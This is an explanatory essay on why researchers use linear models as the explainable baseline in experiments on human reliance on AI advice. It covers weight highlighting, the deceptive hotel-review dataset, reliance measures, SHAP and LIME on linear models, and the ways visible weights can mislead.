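# Why simple linear models serve as the explainable baseline in studies of human reliance on AI

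## Linear models, their weights and the experiments that show them to people

People often make decisions with advice from a computer model. A judge setting bail may have a risk score for the defendant, and a doctor may see a suggested diagnosis next to a scan. The study of such situations is called human-AI decision making. Its researchers mainly run experiments in which they give people a task, give some of them a model's help, and compare how well people do with and without it.

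Many of these experiments use a linear model, which multiplies each measured input by a fixed number, adds up the results and predicts from the total. Linear models are small and old by the standards of current AI, but *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed over 100 papers in the field and found that more of them used "shallow" models, which include linear models and decision trees, than deep neural networks. Linear models are attractive partly because researchers can show the fixed numbers on screen, so people can see how the model got its answer.

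### The linear score

A linear model starts from features, which are the measured inputs: a defendant's age, say, or whether a certain word occurs in a review. Write them as x₁ to xₙ. Each feature has its own weight (also called a coefficient), w₁ to wₙ, and one further constant, b, belongs to no feature. The score is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

When there are two possible answers, the model chooses one class if the score s is above zero and the other if it is below zero.

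For text, the usual features are the words themselves. A "bag-of-words" model ignores word order and has a feature for every word in the vocabulary, which equals 1 if the word occurs in the text and 0 if it does not. Some versions count occurrences or rescale for length.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model sorts hotel reviews into deceptive ones, with positive scores, and genuine ones, with negative scores. Its weight for "Chicago" is +0.9, its weight for "my" is +0.5, its weight for "on" is −0.3, and b is −0.2. A review contains all three words, and every other word in it has a weight of zero. Then

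s = 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.9

and the model calls the review deceptive. Without "my" the score would fall to +0.4, which is still deceptive. Without "Chicago" it would fall to exactly zero, on the border between the two classes.

The weights come from training examples with known answers. A linear support vector machine, or SVM, chooses the weights that leave the widest margin between the two classes, with a penalty for every training example that lands inside the margin or on the wrong side. Logistic regression turns the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and chooses the weights that make the known answers as probable as possible. If the invented weights above came from logistic regression, the score of +0.9 would mean a probability of about 71 per cent that the review is deceptive. An SVM's score does not give a probability by itself. The two methods usually produce somewhat different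 weights from the same data, but people read them in the same way.

### From weights to coloured words

Someone with a minute to judge a review can't use a list of several thousand weights, so researchers show the weights as colours. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) ranked the words in each review by the absolute value of their SVM weights and highlighted the top ten. In the unsigned version, all ten words are blue, with darker shades for larger weights. In the signed version, words that count towards "deceptive" are red and words that count towards "genuine" are green, with the same shading.

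In the invented review, unsigned highlights would make "Chicago" dark blue, "my" medium blue and "on" pale blue. Participants could not tell that "on" counts toward the opposite label. Signed highlights would make "Chicago" and "my" red and "on" green. In one of the real reviews that Lai, Liu and Tan used, an effusive thank-you for a stay in Chicago, seven words were red ("ask", "back", "be", "chicago", "i", "my", "will") and three were green ("on", "that", "very").

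When highlights show the sign of each weight, a participant who sees seven reds and three greens has a strong hint of the model's prediction, even if the prediction isn't stated. Lai and Tan (2019) left the signs out of their highlights in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* to avoid giving the prediction away.

The colours show only part of the calculation, because they leave out the constant b, the words below the top ten and the exact sizes of the weights. If a review has one word at +0.9 and three words at −0.3, and b is still −0.2, the word weights cancel out. The score is then −0.2, and the model classifies the review as genuine. A participant would see one dark red word and three pale green ones, and couldn't tell from the screen which way the model would classify the review.

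The same method works for tables of facts about a person. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release, and coloured all seven features of each defendant, such as age and number of prior arrests. In the basic version they showed the colours without the numbers, because they expected the numbers to add mental effort and little else. When word features are 1 or 0, the weight of a word in the text is also its contribution to the score. But an age of 43 contributes 43 times its weight, so comparing raw weights across features can mislead unless the researcher first puts the features on a common scale.

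A deep model such as BERT, a neural network for text with many layers, has no single weight for each word, because every word passes through millions of shared parameters. To highlight words, researchers mostly compute a post-hoc explanation, using a separate method after training. LIME, for example, fits a small linear model to the deep model's behaviour around a single case and reports the linear model's weights. SHAP averages how much each feature adds to the prediction over the different orders in which the features could be added. Either method can produce red and green words that look just like an SVM's, but the SVM's colours come from the model's own weights, whereas LIME's come from an approximation of the model.

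### The hotel reviews, and why researchers want a hard task

The reviews in these examples come from a dataset used often in this literature. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) built the first half of it in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. They paid 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, a dollar each to write fake reviews. Each worker had to imagine working in a hotel's marketing department for a boss who wanted a realistic, flattering review that seemed to come from a customer. For genuine reviews, the researchers took five-star reviews of the same 20 Chicago hotels from TripAdvisor. They dropped those by first-time reviewers, which seemed more likely to be fake, and picked 400 whose lengths matched the invented ones.

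In 2013, Ott, Cardie and Hancock's *Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam* added negative reviews, which brought the total to 800 genuine and 800 invented. Lai and Tan say all the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, but according to the catalogue entry for Aston University's *Deceptive Opinion Spam Corpus v1.4* (2022), the negative ones came from six sites, including Expedia and Yelp. The invented reviews are certain to be fake because the researchers commissioned them, but the others are only presumed genuine.

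People are bad at telling the two apart. Ott and colleagues first tried Mechanical Turk workers as judges and found that some seemed to click at random, so they turned to three student volunteers, who each judged 160 reviews. The students got 61.9, 56.9 and 53.1 per cent right, where guessing would give 50, and for two of the three a statistical test could not rule out guessing. All three leaned towards believing what they read, and one of them called fewer than 12 per cent of the reviews deceptive. A linear SVM with single words as its features got 88.4 per cent right on hotels that were absent from its training data, and the best version, which added word pairs and psychological word categories, got 89.8. In that best version "chicago" and "my" were the two heaviest signs of a deceptive review, and "on" was among the heaviest signs of a truthful one. (Ott and colleagues gave truthful reviews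 the positive scores, so their signs run opposite to those in the invented example.)

The case for studying human decisions on a task that people can barely do rests on a distinction that Lai, Liu and Tan draw between two uses of a model. In the emulating mode, the model learns to copy a human ability, such as recognising which photographs contain a horse. People's answers serve as the correct labels, so people need little help except with sheer volume. In the discovering mode, the correct label comes from an event in the world, such as whether a defendant on bail committed a crime or whether a reviewer stayed at the hotel. A model trained on such outcomes can pick up patterns that people overlook or would not believe. If an explanation can convey those patterns, people might make better decisions than before. The experiments test that possibility, and the emulating mode would leave hardly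 any room to see such an improvement.

The boundary between the two modes is blurry and depends on who is deciding. Lai, Liu and Tan point out that a novice may still learn something from a model that only emulates experts. Liu, Lai and Tan observe that judging the sentiment of an English review may be easy for a native speaker and hard for someone else.

Hotel reviews were also a practical choice. Most people read online reviews, so crowdworkers are acceptable stand-ins for the people who face the problem in real life, but not for judges or radiologists. Lai and Tan also wanted a task that few people would hand over entirely to a machine, and they argue that a government should not have the power to block people's writing automatically. They compare the task with criminal sentencing, where the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a score from the COMPAS risk tool should not determine whether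 an offender goes to prison.

Lai and colleagues warn in their survey that a harder task may make people rely on the model more from the start, so findings may not carry over to work in which people outperform the model. People with no intuition for a task also have little basis for recognizing when the model is wrong. If "Chicago" is highlighted in red, a participant may have no way to tell whether it is a real clue that nobody would have thought of or an accident of the data. Lai, Liu and Tan acknowledge that detecting deception might be too hard for a short tutorial to help much.

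### The usual experiment

Nearly every study compares how well people do alone, how well the model does alone, and how well people do with the model's help. Lai and Tan's experiment is a fair example. They trained a linear SVM on 80 per cent of the 1,600 reviews and tested it on the other 320, of which it labelled 87 per cent correctly. Then they recruited people on Mechanical Turk to label reviews from the same 320. The control group saw only the text, and each of the other groups saw the text with a different kind of help. Every group had 80 members who each judged 20 reviews, so each group produced 1,600 judgements, or five for every test review. Participants first went through three examples and had to pass an attention check. They earned five cents a review, plus a 40 per cent bonus for each correct answer.

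Each person took part in only one group, because someone who has learned that "my" is suspicious can't be made to forget it before serving as a control. Lai, Liu and Tan kept the 20 reviews and the 80 people per condition, and assigned participants to conditions at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill and patience, so a difference in accuracy larger than chance would produce must come from the help.

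Participants working "with the model's help" received different kinds of help. Some of Lai and Tan's participants saw ten words in blue and a note describing them as "important words which machine learning classifiers use". Others saw the model's prediction alone, with highlights, or with a statement that the model was about 87 per cent accurate. Lai, Liu and Tan first trained some groups with written guidelines or worked examples. A result about "explanations" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the participants could also see the prediction.

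Studies also differ in when participants see the model's help. In a concurrent design, the help appears together with the case, as it did for Lai and Tan's participants. In a sequential design, participants first give their own answer, then see the model's advice and may revise their answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on models at the right moments. Of these, 20 used the sequential design and 4 used the concurrent one (some used both).

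The most common measure of success is accuracy, the share of cases that people get right. Agreement is the share of cases in which their answer matches the model's prediction. It measures reliance, meaning how far people's decisions follow the model, but it does so imperfectly in a concurrent design because someone who would have said "deceptive" anyway counts as agreeing. A sequential design can distinguish people who were influenced by the advice from those who already agreed with it.

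Agreement is more informative when researchers split it by whether the model was right. Following the model when it is wrong is over-reliance, and rejecting it when it is right is under-reliance. Terms vary between papers. Lai and Tan call agreement "trust", and Liu, Lai and Tan speak of "overtrust" and "undertrust". Raees and Papangelis use "trust" for an attitude and "reliance" for observable behaviour. Their usage is better because a person may distrust a system and still have to use it.

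With two possible answers, these measures fit together exactly. Let m be the model's accuracy, r the share of its correct predictions that people follow, and q the share of its wrong predictions that they reject. Rejecting a wrong prediction leaves only the right answer, so

accuracy of assisted people = m × r + (1 − m) × q

In a simulation task, the participant looks at a case and predicts the model's output. The prediction is correct if it matches that output, even when the model is wrong. Researchers use this task to test whether people understand the model. Someone who knew the constant and every weight in the invented example could get a perfect score by doing the sum, and still have no idea whether the reviewer had ever been to the hotel. Researchers also ask people how well they think they understand the model, but Lai and colleagues caution in their survey that these ratings can be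 much higher than people's actual understanding.

### Two gaps with one name

The unassisted gap is the model's accuracy minus the accuracy of people working without it. The assisted gap is the model's accuracy minus the accuracy of people working with it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model gets 85 per cent right, people alone get 55 and people with the model get 72. The unassisted gap is then 30 points and the assisted gap is 13, so the model's help raised people's accuracy by 17 points.

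Papers use "the performance gap" both for the difference in accuracy between the model and people who have its help and for the difference between the model and people alone, sometimes within a few pages. Liu, Lai and Tan use the first meaning in their introduction and the second when they describe their tasks, where they put the gap at about 7 points for predicting reoffending and about 20 for guessing a person's profession from a short biography. They also report an "accuracy gain", which is the accuracy of people with the model's help minus the accuracy of the model.

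The unassisted gap depends on the task, the model and the people recruited, so changing the screen does not alter it. The assisted gap also depends on the help people receive, so the two gaps can change separately. A large unassisted gap means people could gain a lot from the model, and if the assisted gap is also large, they have not done so.

When assisted people do better than both the model alone and people alone, researchers speak of complementary performance. The assisted gap is then below zero. The formula for assisted accuracy shows what this takes:

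assisted gap = m × (1 − r) − (1 − m) × q

The first term is the correct predictions that people reject, and the second is the model's errors that they catch. If a model is right on 87 of 100 reviews and people follow it on 90 per cent of those 87, they lose 8.7 correct answers. To match the model's accuracy, they must catch 8.7 of its 13 mistakes, or about two in three, on a task where unaided people do little better than guess. They could close the gap more easily by copying every prediction without reading the review.

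## The reasons researchers give for choosing a linear model

More accurate models were available when researchers ran most of these experiments, so choosing a linear one needs some justification. The early hotel-review papers justify it only briefly. Lai and Tan noted that a linear SVM already beat people by a wide margin and that linear classifiers are "generally considered more interpretable". A year later, Lai, Liu and Tan wrote that linear models are "typically deemed interpretable". Neither team cites a test of this claim, though it seems reasonable, since anyone who has a linear model's weights can recalculate its prediction.

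In 2021, Liu, Lai and Tan gave three reasons for choosing a linear model. Linear models are easier to explain than deep ones, which makes them a good starting point for interactive explanations, where people change the inputs and see how the prediction changes. People had also done better with explanations from a simple model than from a deep one, though the only evidence was a single experiment by the same three researchers. Finally, even a linear model outperformed people by a sizable margin.

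That lead is the unassisted gap. These are the accuracies Liu, Lai and Tan list, in per cent, for cases that resemble the training data:

| Task | People alone | Linear model | Unassisted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the terms of pretrial release (ICPSR data) | 60.9 | 68.4 | 7.5 |
| Reoffending within two years (COMPAS data) | 60.0 | 65.5 | 5.5 |
| Profession from a short biography | 63.5 | 84.1 | 20.6 |
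| Deceptive hotel reviews | about 51 | about 87 | about 36 |

On the hotel reviews, the model's weights evidently carry information about fakes that people working alone don't use. The small gaps between the model and people are weaker evidence of such information, because a linear model also gives the same defendant the same score every time, while a crowdworker gets tired or clicks carelessly. The 5.5-point gap on the COMPAS data may come partly from that consistency rather than from a pattern worth teaching.

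A linear model that is considerably more accurate than people is good enough for an experiment on explanations. That doesn't justify choosing it over a deep model, which would often be more accurate still. Liu, Lai and Tan also consider a hypothesis from Bansal and colleagues that people and a model are most likely to achieve complementary performance when their separate accuracies are close. If so, a slightly weaker model might help. The accuracy gaps in the two recidivism tasks are close to the gap on the law-school test questions that Bansal and colleagues used, where people alone got about 58 per cent right and the model 65.

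### The cost in accuracy

Lai, Liu and Tan compared the accuracy of a linear SVM and BERT on the hotel reviews. The SVM labelled 86.3 per cent of the 320 test reviews correctly and BERT labelled 90.9 per cent, a difference of 15 reviews. BERT made about a third fewer mistakes. With so few test reviews, each percentage has a margin of error of three to four points. BERT also had slightly less training data, because the researchers trained it on 70 per cent of the reviews and kept another 10 per cent for choosing its settings, whereas they could use all 80 per cent to train the SVM. BERT dates from 2018, so the gap between the SVM and the best model available today could be larger.

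Losing 4.6 points matters little in a study of human decisions, because people could still improve a lot with help from either model. The loss would be harder to accept in a system that filtered real reviews.

A linear model may be just as accurate as a more complex one when the data are a table with few features. Lai and colleagues say in their survey that shallow models can compete with deep ones on such tasks. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) cite half a dozen earlier works as evidence that simple, transparent models can be as accurate as black boxes.

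In the 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued more broadly that courts and hospitals should use readable models from the start. Rudin argued that interpretability often does not reduce accuracy when the data are structured and the features are meaningful. Rudin also argued that post-hoc explanations cannot be completely faithful to a black box, because an explanation that matched it everywhere would be an equivalent model that people could read, making the black box unnecessary.

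Rudin's argument about which systems to deploy also bears on experiments. If it is right, a study with a linear model examines the kind of system that ought to be advising judges. The argument is weaker for text and images, where deep models tend to have a clearer advantage. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, held that large datasets had made complex models more worth using, and they developed SHAP to help people interpret those models.

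### How common the practice is

Lai and colleagues grouped the papers in their survey by whether they used deep models, shallow models or "Wizard of Oz" output, which researchers make up by hand. They list 36 papers with shallow models, 20 with deep ones and 11 with invented output, and a few papers appear in more than one group. They mention that shallow models are often easier to train and debug, in addition to being interpretable.

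However, "shallow" is a much wider category than "linear" and also includes decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and small neural networks. Only 12 of the 36 papers are listed under linear or logistic regression. Another six used support vector machines, which can be linear or not, and three of those are the hotel-review and recidivism studies by Lai, Liu and Tan. So roughly half of the papers in the shallow group, and about a quarter of all the papers in the table, used a linear model.

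*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides a newer count, which pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It uses the survey's three categories but counts effect sizes, meaning single comparisons of people's performance with and without a model. Of the 370 effect sizes, 198 come from deep models, 65 from Wizard of Oz studies and the remaining 107 from shallow models. This order is the reverse of the survey's. The two counts suggest a move towards deep models but don't measure it, because one experiment can supply many effect sizes and the newer count includes only experiments that reported the performance of people alone, the model alone and the two together.

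Since then, many studies have given participants advice from a language model. *Who Does What?* (2026) reviews 113 such papers from 2023 to 2025. Of the 236 models in their decision-making systems, 112 were from OpenAI's GPT series and 28 from Meta's Llama. The review excluded studies without language models, so it doesn't show what share of studies use linear ones. But it does show that many researchers now use language models, so one who picks a linear model needs a better reason than convenience.

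### An explanation with no approximation error

The better reasons concern experimental control. If participants see highlights computed from a deep model and decide no better than before, the highlights may have been useless to them or may have misrepresented the model. Highlights taken from a linear SVM's weights can't misrepresent the model in that way, because the model computes its predictions directly from those weights.

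The usual explanation methods confirm this when researchers apply them to a linear model, as a short derivation for SHAP shows. SHAP starts from the average prediction, when nothing about the case is known, and asks how the expected prediction changes as the features become known one at a time. Write μⱼ for the average value of feature j in the data, and v(S) for the expected score when only the features in the set S are known. If the features are statistically independent, the known ones carry no information about the rest, and each unknown feature enters a linear score at its average:

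v(S) = b + (sum of wᵢxᵢ over the features in S) + (sum of wᵢμᵢ over the other features)

Now let feature j become known as well. A single term changes, from wⱼμⱼ to wⱼxⱼ, and so

v(S with j added) − v(S) = wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)

The right-hand side does not depend on S, so feature j makes the same difference wherever it comes in the order. The average over all orders is therefore that same difference, and the SHAP value of feature j is wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ). Lundberg and Lee state this result and credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with noting it earlier, and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) has a line-by-line proof. The base value, which is the expected score when no feature is known, is b plus the sum of all the wᵢμᵢ. Lundberg and Lee give it as b alone, which is correct only if the wᵢμᵢ sum to zero, for instance because the researcher has shifted every feature to have an average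 of zero.

In the earlier invented hotel review, the weights are +0.9 for "Chicago", +0.5 for "my" and −0.3 for "on", and b is −0.2. If no other word has a weight, and the three words occur in 40, 50 and 60 per cent of all reviews respectively, the base value is +0.23. The SHAP values are +0.54 for "Chicago", +0.25 for "my" and −0.12 for "on". These and the base value add up to the score of +0.9.

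These numbers differ from the weights because SHAP compares the review with an average one. If "my" occurred in 90 per cent of reviews, its SHAP value would shrink to +0.05, but its weight would stay at +0.5 and a highlight based on that weight would be just as dark. SHAP also assigns values to missing words. The absence of "on" from a review would add +0.18 towards "deceptive", which highlighting can't show because the word isn't in the text.

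Words in real reviews are not independent, since a review that mentions "Michigan" is more likely to mention "Avenue". *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) distinguishes two ways of dealing with this. The interventional version fills in the unknown features from their overall distribution, whatever the known ones are, and the formula above still holds. The observational version uses the known features to make better guesses about the unknown ones. "Michigan" can then receive credit even if its weight is zero, because its presence makes "Avenue" more likely. The observational version is much harder to compute, since the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of features. For an experiment on how people use a model, the interventional version seems right, because a word with zero weight has no effect on the prediction that participants see.

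### When other methods agree

LIME removes random groups of words from a review, records the model's score each time, and fits a small linear model to the results. If the original model is itself linear, the fit is perfect and each word's coefficient equals wⱼxⱼ, however heavily LIME weights nearby samples. For a deep model, that weighting matters a good deal. Even with a linear model, the coefficients can differ from wⱼxⱼ for two reasons. LIME normally includes a penalty for complexity, which can shrink the coefficients or drop the small ones. And if a researcher uses LIME to explain the probability from logistic regression instead of the score, it has to approximate a curve with a straight line.

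Gradient methods measure how fast the score changes as a feature changes. For a linear model, this rate is always wⱼ, and some methods multiply it by the feature's value. DeepLIFT, a related method for neural networks, compares each feature with a reference value rⱼ that the user picks. The table gives each method's result for the word "Chicago" and for a defendant aged 43, assuming a weight for age of −0.02 per year and an average age of 33 (invented figures again).

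| Method, applied to a linear score | Value for feature j | "Chicago" | Age 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, or plain gradient | wⱼ | +0.90 | −0.02 |
| Gradient times input, or LIME without a penalty and with zero as "off" | wⱼxⱼ | +0.90 | −0.86 |
| DeepLIFT with reference rⱼ | wⱼ(xⱼ − rⱼ) | depends on rⱼ | depends on rⱼ |
| SHAP with independent features | wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ) | +0.54 | −0.20 |

For a linear model, DeepLIFT gives the same attributions as SHAP if the user picks each feature's average as the reference, and the same as gradient times input if the user picks zero. LIME would also match SHAP if switching a feature off meant setting it to its average. So the experimenter still has to choose what to compare each feature with, but can work out by hand how much the choice changes the attributions.

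Explanation methods can disagree about a deep model for reasons that nobody can work out by hand. Lai, Liu and Tan drew two sets of highlights from the same BERT model. The highlights from LIME had positive or negative signs. The others came from attention, the internal numbers that govern how much the network draws on each word, and had no signs because those numbers lie between 0 and 1. They also cite earlier work of Lai's in which different methods produced very different explanations for the same texts, and were less consistent for deep models than for simple ones such as a linear SVM. A participant who does badly with BERT's highlights may be struggling with BERT's patterns, the method's errors or the lack of signs. With a linear SVM, the researcher can rule out the method's errors.

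### What-if questions and fixed predictions

Exact weights also make it easy to calculate how changing a feature affects the score. If feature j changes by some amount, the score changes by wⱼ times that amount, whatever the other features are. For example, deleting "my" from any review that contains it lowers the invented score by 0.5.

Liu, Lai and Tan used this property in their interactive screens. Participants could move a slider to make a defendant older, or pick another type of offence from a menu, and see whether the prediction changed. In the biographies, they could click a word to remove it and click again to put it back. These screens also listed the weights as numbers, because people would be able to see the weights' effect by changing the what-if profile.

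A deep model could answer the same questions just as exactly, because the computer can rerun it on the edited text. But what a participant learns from one review may not hold for another, because the effect of deleting "my" depends on the words around it. In a linear model, deleting "my" changes the score by the same amount in every review, although whether the predicted label flips still depends on how close the score was to zero.

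Researchers can also change how much people see of a linear model without changing its predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this with models that predicted apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York. Some participants were given a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others were given one that used eight. Within each group, half saw the model's weights and half saw a black box. Everyone saw all eight features of every apartment.

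The comparison works only if the two-feature and eight-feature models make the same predictions. To achieve this, the researchers first trained the two-feature model and rounded its weights to make them readable. They reused those two weights and the constant in the larger model and trained only its six remaining weights. Each model explained 82 per cent of the variation in prices. The researchers then rounded the predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose apartments for which the rounded predictions matched. The one exception was a real one-bedroom flat with two bathrooms. The models predicted different prices for it, so the researchers compared only the open and closed versions for that flat.

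Nobody could run the open half of this experiment with BERT, because participants would learn nothing from a screen full of its parameters. In a Wizard of Oz study, researchers write the predictions themselves, which gives them even more control than a linear model does. However, the explanations then describe a model that doesn't exist, and Lai and colleagues warn in their survey that realistic model behaviour is hard to invent. A linear model makes real predictions and real mistakes, and researchers can explain both completely.

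### If people fail even here

This control supports an inference that matters beyond linear models. It can go in four steps:

1. People often make poor use of a model's advice, and one suspected cause is opacity, meaning that they can't see how the model reached its answer.
2. With a linear model, researchers can remove the opacity by showing the calculation itself.
3. In some experiments, people who see the calculation still make poor use of the advice.
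4. Opacity therefore can't be the whole cause.

The apartment study is an example of the third step. Participants who saw the two-feature model's weights were better at predicting its output, but they followed its predictions no more closely than participants who used the eight-feature model with its weights hidden, even though doing so would have made them more accurate.

The conclusion is modest and, for a model that small, hard to dispute. It is weaker for the hotel reviews, because the ten coloured words are only part of the calculation and the model stays partly opaque. The argument also applies only when exact weights fail to help people. If they did help, LIME's approximation of a deep model still might not.

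We can conclude that people who fail with a linear model will also fail with a deep one, whose explanations are only approximate, only if we also assume that exact weights are the easiest kind of explanation to use. Lundberg and Lee come close to stating this assumption when they write that a simple model "perfectly represents itself and is easy to understand". The first half of that sentence is true by definition, but the second half is a claim about people that needs testing.

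An exact explanation may not be the most useful one. Lai, Liu and Tan gave some participants written guidelines, one of which says that genuine reviews tend to be more specific about spatial layout. This describes the SVM only vaguely, and no one could compute a score from it. The SVM's weight of −0.3 for "on" is exact and may reflect the same pattern, since people who have been in a room write about what was on the desk. Readers could easily find the guideline more useful than the weight. If so, a study in which weights failed to help people would show that weights are a poor way to explain things to them, and a deep model with a rougher but better-chosen explanation might help them more.

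## Why visible weights can still be hard to read

A weight gives the exact effect of one feature on the score, with the other features held fixed. People usually want to know something else, such as whether the feature is a sign of the outcome or how much it changes the chances, which the weight alone is often not enough to determine. So a person may see every number in a linear model, calculate the score correctly, and still draw false conclusions about why the model works or when to doubt it.

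Visible weights can be hard to read for reasons other than a dislike of arithmetic. Some of the obstacles below would mislead even a statistician who had only the weights to go on.

### Near-duplicate features

Suppose a model predicts an outcome from two features that are almost copies of each other. Put both features and the outcome on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The features correlate with each other at ρ, and with the outcome at r₁ and r₂. Ordinary least squares, the standard method that minimises the squared errors, gives the weights

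w₁ = (r₁ − ρr₂) / (1 − ρ²)

w₂ = (r₂ − ρr₁) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose two features have a correlation of ρ = 0.98 with each other, and correlations of r₁ = 0.60 and r₂ = 0.55 with the outcome. Both features rise with the outcome, and about equally. But their weights are +1.54 and −0.96, so a reader would think that the second feature counts heavily against the outcome. Dividing by 1 − ρ², which is only 0.04 here, magnifies small differences between the correlations. If another sample from the same population gave the same ρ but correlations of 0.59 and 0.58 with the outcome, the weights would be +0.55 and +0.05.

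The two pairs of weights give almost the same predictions. A case one standard deviation above average on both features gets 0.58 from the first pair and 0.59 from the second. The data determine the sum of the two weights quite precisely but barely constrain how that sum is split between them.

Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, found the same thing in real data. In one of their datasets, the model predicts the temperature below which a superconductor loses all electrical resistance. The dataset covers about 21,000 superconductors. Its 81 features are mostly averages and other statistics of the properties of each material's elements, so many nearly repeat one another. When the researchers fitted the model to 500 random samples of 810 materials, the weights often varied between samples by at least their average size.

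Larger samples solved only part of the problem. With 16,200 materials in each sample, the weights became stable, and the model was about as accurate on new materials as on its training data. But the mean atomic mass and the geometric mean of the atomic mass still had weights of opposite sign, even though the two features carry almost the same information and correlate with the temperature in the same direction.

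Statisticians measure the instability with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²ⱼ), where R²ⱼ is the share of feature j's variation that the other features can predict. In the invented example the factor is about 25, which makes the typical error in each weight five times as large as it would be if the features were unrelated. A factor above 10 is severe by a common rule of thumb. Sharma and colleagues got a factor of around 10,000 for one superconductor feature, a weighted average of atomic radius. That feature had one of the largest weights in the model.

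The usual remedy is ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. In the invented example, a penalty of 0.1 gives weights of +0.48 and +0.07, which removes the false minus sign, but a penalty of 0.01 gives +1.12 and −0.54. The sign of the second weight depends on a setting the reader never sees, while the prediction for the same case moves only from 0.55 to 0.58. Researchers normally choose the penalty that gives the best predictions, and Sharma and colleagues warn that this penalty may not make the weights most meaningful.

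### Features that cancel noise in other features

A model can also give a weight to a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model has to give age a weight to correct each reading for that rise.

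To put invented numbers on this, let a healthy person's pressure be about 100 plus half their age, and let the disease add 20 at any age. A good model is then

score = pressure − 0.5 × age − 110

where a positive score means disease. A 70-year-old with a pressure of 140 scores −5, and a 30-year-old with a pressure of 135 scores +10. Both predictions make sense. But a reader who sees the weight of −0.5 may well conclude that the disease mostly affects the young, when it is equally common at every age.

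Age is a suppressor variable here, meaning that it improves the prediction only by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the danger for brain research, using the hypothetical example of a surgeon who relies on such weights to decide where to cut. In the paper's simplest case, one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the heartbeat. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first, so the weights are +1 and −1, and the two sensors look equally important.

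A feature that looks useless on its own can even have the larger weight. In another constructed case, the first sensor alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct answer, and the second only 0.04. The best combination of the two reaches 0.92 and gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that such examples refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret, and cites Rudin's case for readable models among the works that express this belief. SHAP and LIME don't solve the problem. Haufe and colleagues list both among the methods that assign importance to suppressors. This is expected from the formulas for linear models, in which a non-zero weight generally produces a non-zero attribution.

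The 2013 neuroimaging paper proposes a remedy for linear models, which is to replace each weight with a number based on how the feature varies with the model's output. In the blood-pressure example, the score is the same on average for old and young people, so age gets zero. In the double-weight example, the second sensor also gets zero. The new numbers show which features are related to what the model detects, but nobody could calculate a prediction from them.

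How much this matters depends on the reader's task. Someone who has to simulate the model needs the −0.5 weight for age, and using zero would be wrong. The weight is also correct for comparing people with equal blood pressure. If two people both have a reading of 140, the younger one is more likely to be ill. But the weight misleads readers who treat age as evidence by itself. Coloured highlights encourage that mistake because each feature gets its own colour and nothing on the screen connects it to the others. The constructed cases prove that a weight can mislead in this way, but they don't show how often this happens in the datasets that people see in experiments.

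### Units and probabilities

The size of a weight depends on the unit used to measure its feature. For example, a model that predicts reoffending might have a weight of −0.02 per year of age and +0.10 per prior arrest. Arrests look five times as important as age, even though the difference between a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old changes the score by 0.8 points, as much as eight arrests. If the modeller recorded age in decades, its weight would be −0.2 and age would look twice as important as arrests, but every prediction would stay the same.

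Standardising the features removes this arbitrariness. If the standard deviation is 12 years for age and 2 for arrests, the weights per standard deviation are −0.24 and +0.20. These can be compared, but few people think in standard deviations. The weights also depend on who is in the dataset, since age would have a smaller standard deviation among students than among the general population.

Logistic regression adds a further difficulty because its score is the logarithm of the odds, not a probability. With a weight of 0.8, one more unit of the feature multiplies the odds by e^0.8, or about 2.2. How much this changes the probability depends on where the case starts. One more unit raises a probability of 50 per cent to 69 per cent, but it raises 95 per cent only to 97.7 and 5 per cent to about 10.5.

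Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, show how hard-to-read weights could matter to people who receive a risk score. Alice has a risk of 10 per cent and Bob has 25, and anything from 50 per cent up counts as high risk. Both learn that a certain feature has a weight of 1.61. A one-unit increase in that feature multiplies the odds by 5. Alice's odds go from 0.111 to 0.556, a risk of about 36 per cent, and Bob's go from 0.333 to 1.667, a risk of 62.5 per cent. The same increase makes Bob high-risk but not Alice, and neither could have seen that from the weight without converting their risk to odds and back.

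Their alternative replaces the S-shaped curve of logistic regression with three straight pieces. The output is 0 for very low scores and 1 for very high ones, and in between it rises in a straight line:

output = 0.5 + s/5.2, with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1

The constant 5.2 fits the curve with the least squared error. Dividing each weight by 5.2 turns it into a change in probability, without retraining the model. The 1.61 becomes 31 percentage points for both Alice and Bob, until someone reaches 0 or 100 per cent. On credit and bankruptcy data, the new model ranked risky cases above safe ones almost as well as the original. Its main drawback is that it turns every risk below about 7 per cent into 0 and every risk above about 93 per cent into 100, so risks of 95 and 97.7 per cent both become 100.

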